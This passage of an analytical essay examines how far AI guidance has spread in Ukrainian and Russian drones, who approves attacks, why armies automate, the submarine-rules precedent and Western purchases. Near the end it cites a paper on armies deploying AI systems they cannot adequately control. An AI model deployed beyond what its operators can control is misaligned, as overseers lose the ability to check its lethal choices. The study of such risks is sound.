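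Defence against drones has the least evidence, although officials discuss it most openly. DSnews.ua reports that Ukraine's air force said in October 2026 that it uses AI in automated gun turrets, but the report doesn't make clear who decides to fire. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the manufacturer who described the Bakhmut test, is building a battery of 64 interceptors that needs a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he told New Scientist his company had not repeated the Bakhmut test. That leaves open whether anyone else has.

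Guidance software has spread to more FPV drones, but it doesn't control more of each flight. For KJZZ's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reporters from the American broadcaster NPR watched a pilot test The Fourth Law's guidance module on a moving car outside Kyiv. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, or about 18 seconds at 100 kilometres an hour. In early 2025, CSIS had already reported an average lock-on distance of 1 kilometre in combat.

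### What share of drones have guidance software

No army has published the share of its drones that carry guidance software. The available counts each cover one purchase, product or model, so they show only the minimum share.

| Period | Guided drones counted | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that Ukraine began buying | Nearly 2 million drones built | 0.5% |
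| November 2024 | 10,000 units of NORDA Dynamics' software delivered | Capacity of 4 million drones a year | 0.25% |
| May 2025 | 30 to 50 Russian V2U-type drones a day | About 11,000 Russian FPV drones a day, from 2025 output | 0.3–0.5% |
| June to August 2026 | Most of 10,000 Ukrainian Hornets | 1.75 million drones, a quarter of Ukraine's planned output for 2026 | 0.3–0.6% |

Each row counts something different, so the shares can't show a trend, even though they look flat. In November 2024, Ukraine's deputy defence minister said several dozen AI systems were on the market, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so even then one company's deliveries were only part of the total. By 2026, The Fourth Law's module was standard on a mass-produced FPV drone. The true Ukrainian share must therefore be higher than 0.6 percent, but how much higher is unknown.

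The most recent measured share covers only one model, the Hornet. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said on September 2 that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that most of their strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. At that rate, Ukraine would use 40,000 a year. Axe puts the annual output of all Ukrainian middle-strike drones in the tens of thousands, so AI-guided drones may already make up a large part of that class, even though they are rare among all drones.

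Analysts can confirm only a small part of this activity. RSIS reports 130 assessed middle-strike attacks on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, while the source's figure implies more than 3,000 Hornet launches a month over the summer. Many Hornets may have missed, hit something other than vehicles or struck without anyone publishing a video.

Russian countermeasures are another sign that autonomous guidance is spreading. Some crews have painted zebra-like stripes on their vehicles, which experts quoted by Euromaidan Press say could confuse software trained on ordinary vehicle shapes and camouflage. The stripes make a truck easier for human pilots to see, so crews would have little reason to paint them unless they expected drones with target recognition.

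Drone use by Ukraine's National Guard doesn't fit Axe's argument that AI guidance largely solved the jamming problem that had frustrated FPV pilots such as Jajcay. Vivdych reports that by September 2026, 70 percent of the drones the Guard used were fibre-optic, so radio-controlled drones with guidance software can have made up no more than 30 percent.

### Who approves a Hornet attack

The answer for Ukraine in the last part of the dated table depends on how the Hornet's targets were chosen. If software chose them in most of those 10,000 attacks without anyone's approval, Ukraine was using autonomous weapons at scale by summer 2026.

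Some descriptions suggest that control has passed to machines. A Janes reference work credits the Hornet with "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets". Ukraine's defence ministry says that when a middle-strike drone reaches its assigned map square, the onboard system looks for military equipment and automatically places a tracking marker on a valid target. In the ministry's account, as Euromaidan Press relays it, no operator confirms the marker.

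Other evidence suggests that an operator usually approves the attack. The Hornet carries a satellite terminal, and RSIS calls drones of this class semi-autonomous. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets.

When the United States restricted Starshield in October 2026, recorded hits on Russian equipment fell by 71 percent on the worst day. Drones that routinely chose their own targets should have been little affected by the loss of the satellite link. The drop is therefore indirect evidence against RSIS's claim that AI guidance removes the need for a link between drone and operator, though one day's count isn't conclusive.

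### What each explanation predicts

Jamming is the usual explanation for the move to autonomy, and UNN calls it one of the main drivers. Other explanations are a shortage of pilots, the need for faster decisions, links that fail without any jamming, and cheaper chips and software. These explanations often predict the same thing, since any of them could lead an army to automate a drone's final approach, but they differ on where software should take over first and what should happen once crews can control drones by cable.

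| Explanation | Where software should take over first | Demand for software once cable is available |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Near jammers and on weapons that use satellite navigation | Falls |
| Too few pilots | Over whole flights, so that one person can run several drones | Stays the same |
| Time pressure | Against fast targets, with or without jamming | Stays the same |
| Links lost without jamming | In dives, behind hills and over long distances | Falls within the cable's reach |
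| Cheaper chips and software | Wherever the software works and costs little | Depends on the price of cable |

According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies had trouble with machine vision in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic drones instead. Jamming doesn't affect a cable link, so this supports the view that jamming drove the search for a solution, but the solution they scaled up first kept the pilot in control. It also counts against pilot shortages as the main cause at short range, since flying by cable takes as much of a pilot's time as flying by radio.

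Interest in fibre-optic drones continued after guidance software improved. In less than four months of 2026, Ukraine delivered 92 percent as many as in all of 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front*. The monthly rate was therefore at least 2.7 times that of the previous year.

The timing shows how much the software mattered. Jamming was already dense in 2023 and 2024, but guided FPV drones weren't in wide use until late 2025. In summer 2024, the head of a Ukrainian drone company blamed weak guidance algorithms for the slow progress. He added that the Russians had spread their jammers along the front instead of keeping them near targets, so drones lost contact soon after launch. Target lock can't help a drone that loses contact with its pilot before it is close enough to lock on.

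In May 2025, another Ukrainian manufacturer, who had been testing machine vision for almost two years, called it "raw". He said FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres. By October 2026, The Fourth Law's software was taking over at that distance. The Institute for the Study of War also blames shortages of investment, computing power and AI specialists for the delay. Jamming gave engineers a reason to build these systems, but when armies could use them depended largely on the technology getting better and cheaper.

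Ukraine's naval drones, first used in a publicly reported attack on October 29, 2022, had a good communications link and stayed under human control. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, a report for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, Kasapoğlu attributes their success to satellite connections that let operators steer throughout a mission. Operators could adapt to changing conditions, and Ukraine could start using the boats sooner than engineers could have developed and certified a fully autonomous one. At sea, no hills block the signal, and the operator can sit safely on shore.

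Russia also kept human operators connected to its drones where it could. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in early 2026, Russian strikes on Ukrainian supply routes relied chiefly on drones with Starlink or mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another. Russia had already been flying V2U drones without modems for months by then. CEPA reports that restrictions on Russia's satellite access disrupted its advantage.

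Beskrestnov reported large numbers of autonomous Molniyas within about six months of those restrictions. The timing is consistent with autonomy replacing a link that a supplier had cut, although Russia may already have been developing the new version. Russia also fitted some Molniyas with cable in November, so its engineers were still looking for ways to keep a pilot connected.

Long-range drones lose contact with their pilots even without jamming. Aviation specialist Kostiantyn Kryvolap told 24 Канал in *Б'ють на 2000 кілометрів* that all Ukrainian long-range drones now carry AI, partly because Starlink doesn't work over Russia. He inferred this from the difficulty of maintaining a connection and cited no inspection of the drones.

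A Russian security source gave a somewhat different account to the state news agency TASS, as quoted by Rozouvan, saying that most Ukrainian drones flew along preset routes but operators still controlled some of those sent against high-value targets. If he is right, Ukraine keeps a person involved in some of the attacks where a mistake would matter most.

Interceptor drones now account for nearly 30 percent of Ukraine's aerial kills, according to UNITED24 Media. Jamming is a weaker explanation for their autonomy, because they usually fly over Ukrainian-held territory, away from most Russian ground jammers. Software steers the last stretch because fast targets leave the operator little time, though some Shaheds also carry jammers. In the case Fedorov described, software handled the approach, but the operator still selected the target with one click.

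Ukraine's shortage of soldiers has likewise led to more remote control than autonomy. Kasapoğlu describes thousands of ground robots that carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and attack positions. He also reports a Ukrainian plan to supply 50,000 in 2026. These robots keep soldiers out of danger but generally still need operators. No army has yet demonstrated a working swarm that would let one operator do the work of many.

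Jamming explains why Russia wanted the V2U drone to work without a modem, but not why it removed the modem. A jammed modem does little harm, and one that works some of the time could still send back pictures. Removing it saves money and weight, and leaves no transmitter for Ukrainian direction finders to detect. UNN quotes Beskrestnov as saying AI can make strike drones less visible to Ukrainian electronic intelligence. If Russia removed the modem to avoid detection, electronic warfare would still be the cause, through the risk of detection as well as jamming.

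Jamming explains the move to camera navigation better than it explains other kinds of autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry says AI helps middle-strike drones cope with jammed satellite signals and also avoid dense air defences, partly through route planning. On the final approach, both jamming and terrain cut the drone's link to its operator, and jamming was much of the early reason for automating that stage.

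Jamming explains less well why drones choose their own targets, because a drone with no link can still hit a fixed target that a person chose. But when jamming cuts the link, an army that wants to hit moving vehicles far behind the front has to restore it, accept more misses or let the drone choose.

To separate the causes more precisely, we would need adoption figures from sectors with heavy and light jamming, which neither army has published. If units in lightly jammed sectors bought guidance modules just as quickly, jamming would be a weaker explanation than most accounts suggest.

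### Submarines and the argument that rules give way

Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR in the story that KJZZ carried that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, "we've lost". He reasoned that machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes minutes, hours or sometimes days. He added that Ukrainians would be unable to argue about the ethics of AI after a defeat.

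Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war and does not sell drones, reaches a similar conclusion. He told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can, and that this will always conflict with international law to some extent. He also calls the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical", because operators come under pressure to defer to the machine. If he is right, an army could formally keep its rule requiring human approval for attacks even after the person giving approval has stopped making real decisions.

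Submarine warfare is a strong precedent for this view. Under the traditional rules, a warship had to stop a merchant ship and bring its crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to do this lost its concealment and exposed its thin hull to gunfire, and it had no room for survivors. Germany abandoned the rules in the waters around Britain in 1915, partly restored them after American protests and dropped them again in February 1917.

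The London Protocol of 1936 then applied the rules explicitly to submarines, and Britain, Germany, Japan and the United States all accepted it. Germany and Britain abandoned the limits in parts of the sea early in the Second World War. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the US Navy ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan.

The punishment was also weak. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had violated the protocol, but it didn't base his sentence on those violations, citing a 1940 British order to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak, between Denmark and Norway, and American practice in the Pacific.

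The comparison between drones and submarines holds where requiring human approval removes most of a weapon's value. If jamming cuts the link before the drone finds a moving target, a crew that must approve the attack can't attack. An enemy without that rule then has an advantage, as a submarine that sank ships without warning did over one that surfaced first.

But drone crews have more ways to comply than submarine crews did. They can use a cable, a satellite link or a relay, or approve a specific target before jamming begins. Azhnyuk's figure of microseconds also exaggerates the machine's speed advantage, because a drone still needs seconds or minutes to reach its target. A one-click approval adds little delay if the operator has a working link and only a few targets to check.

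The submarine rules also did not restrict who made the decision. A captain still chose each ship, and a navy that declared a whole area open to attack no longer needed to distinguish merchant ships from warships there. Drones that fail to distinguish trucks from buses, or one army from the other, endanger the side that launches them as well as civilians. Breaking the rules also hurt Germany politically, because its 1917 campaign helped bring the United States into the war.

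### Why commanders may keep people in control

Ukraine's experience supports the opposite argument, that commanders want weapons that behave predictably. In their study for Ifri, Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian forces used AI mainly to speed up analysis and assist pilots, while people kept control of lethal decisions. They write that reliability, speed and cost currently take priority over full automation.

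Russia's Lancet drone provides the best example. In footage published in January 2024, one locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Russia then apparently switched the lock-on feature off, according to the technology journalist David Hambling. Its commanders had strong reason to want a drone that could beat jamming, but they were better off without a feature that could waste a $50,000 weapon.

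The software's limits are another reason for caution. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman told UNN that the software compares images without understanding the situation as an operator does. Even so, Fire Point's chief executive, Iryna Terekh, says some of the designs the company uses have a human on the loop and others have a human in the loop.

This argument becomes weaker as software improves, because unreliable software is part of the reason for restraint. Lancet operators, for example, reportedly resumed using target lock later. If commanders had kept people in control only because the software was unreliable, they would hand over more decisions as it improved. People who object to a machine choosing whom to kill, or who want one person to be responsible, would still object even if the software never made a mistake.

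In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) consider whether urgency and scarce resources could push armies in conflicts other than wars between great powers to deploy AI systems that they can't adequately control. They find this plausible but highly conditional on how much speed and capability an army gives up for safety, and on whether that loss outweighs its preference for predictable weapons. They are concerned with far more capable systems than the trackers on FPV drones, and they call this part of their analysis the most speculative.

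### How far a war for survival generalises

The best evidence of drones attacking without an operator comes from Russia, although Hoskins's argument about existential threats should apply most strongly to Ukraine. Ukraine is fighting for its survival as a state, while Russia started the war and could end it without ceasing to exist. A threat to national survival therefore can't be necessary for using such drones. Russia's looser policy, the loss of its satellite links and its greater tolerance for civilian deaths may matter more.

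Ukraine is also unusual in having fought for years along a long front, with dense jamming, cheap drones and too few soldiers. An army in a short war or a peacekeeping mission would have less reason to accept a high rate of mistaken attacks, and more to lose politically from each one. An air force defending a ship against a mass attack might have even less time to act than Ukraine does, but also targets that are easier to identify.

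Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars like this one are nevertheless likely to speed up competition in military AI, because they show other countries what works and spread the technology. This can happen even if those countries don't face the same threat. A general who expects to fight Russia or a similarly equipped army may want guided drones long before any war begins.

### What Western forces have bought and changed

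The clearest effect on Western forces so far is interest in cheap drones like those used in Ukraine. American purchases centre on Perennial Autonomy, the company that makes the Hornet. In January 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force awarded it a $5.2 million contract for the Bumblebee V2, a small drone that crashes into enemy aircraft. Stars and Stripes (2026) notes that this approach copies Ukraine's use of cheap interceptors. *Bumblebee drone to bolster US counter-UAS capabilities* (Cranny-Evans, 2026) reports that the Bumblebee had already been used in semi-autonomous attacks on people in Ukraine.

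The U.S. Army also bought 50 Merops interceptor systems. It then obtained about $6 million worth of Merops, Hornet and Bumblebee equipment through a bailment agreement, under which a supplier hands over equipment without selling it. Deliveries ended in February, and units in Europe began training with the equipment.

A much larger contract followed in May, with a ceiling of $500 million over three years. The official notice, *Joint Interagency Task Force 401 awards $500 million counter-UAS contract* (Scher, 2026), states that American forces in the Middle East were already using the three systems. The ceiling only limits what the Pentagon may order, though Militarnyi's *Pentagon to Buy $500 Million Worth of AI Drones Tested in Ukraine* presents the whole sum as a planned purchase. Janes reports that the Pentagon had ordered nothing under this contract by July 8. The Bumblebee deal and the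 bailment together come to about $11 million, or 2 percent of the ceiling.

American forces were still testing the equipment that summer. The Bumblebee V2 had gone through nine weeks of evaluation by July, and Marines launched a Hornet during an exercise in California later that month. These purchases give American forces weapons with much of the hardware needed to choose people as targets without approval, but they are not evidence that the United States has accepted drones that do so.

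European armies have learned from Ukrainian crews as well as their software. In Hedgehog, a 2025 NATO exercise, Ukrainian drone operators playing the enemy simulated the destruction of 17 armoured vehicles and put two battalions out of action in a day, according to RSIS. Ukraine has since offered its targeting technology to Britain, according to Litnarovych, and Britain has agreed to use Ukrainian battlefield data to develop drone swarms.

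American doctrine has moved further toward autonomy than American purchases have. In targeting guidance revised in April 2026, the Pentagon wrote that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", Bloomberg reported. The Pentagon also warned of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself.

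It is unclear how much of this revision comes from Ukraine. According to Militarnyi, Pentagon officials say the war has significantly changed their approach to unmanned systems. But the Joint Staff attributed the new guidance to exercises, wargames and forecasts, among other sources, and the United States had also recently fought Iran.

In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of the Bloomberg story. On September 30, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*).
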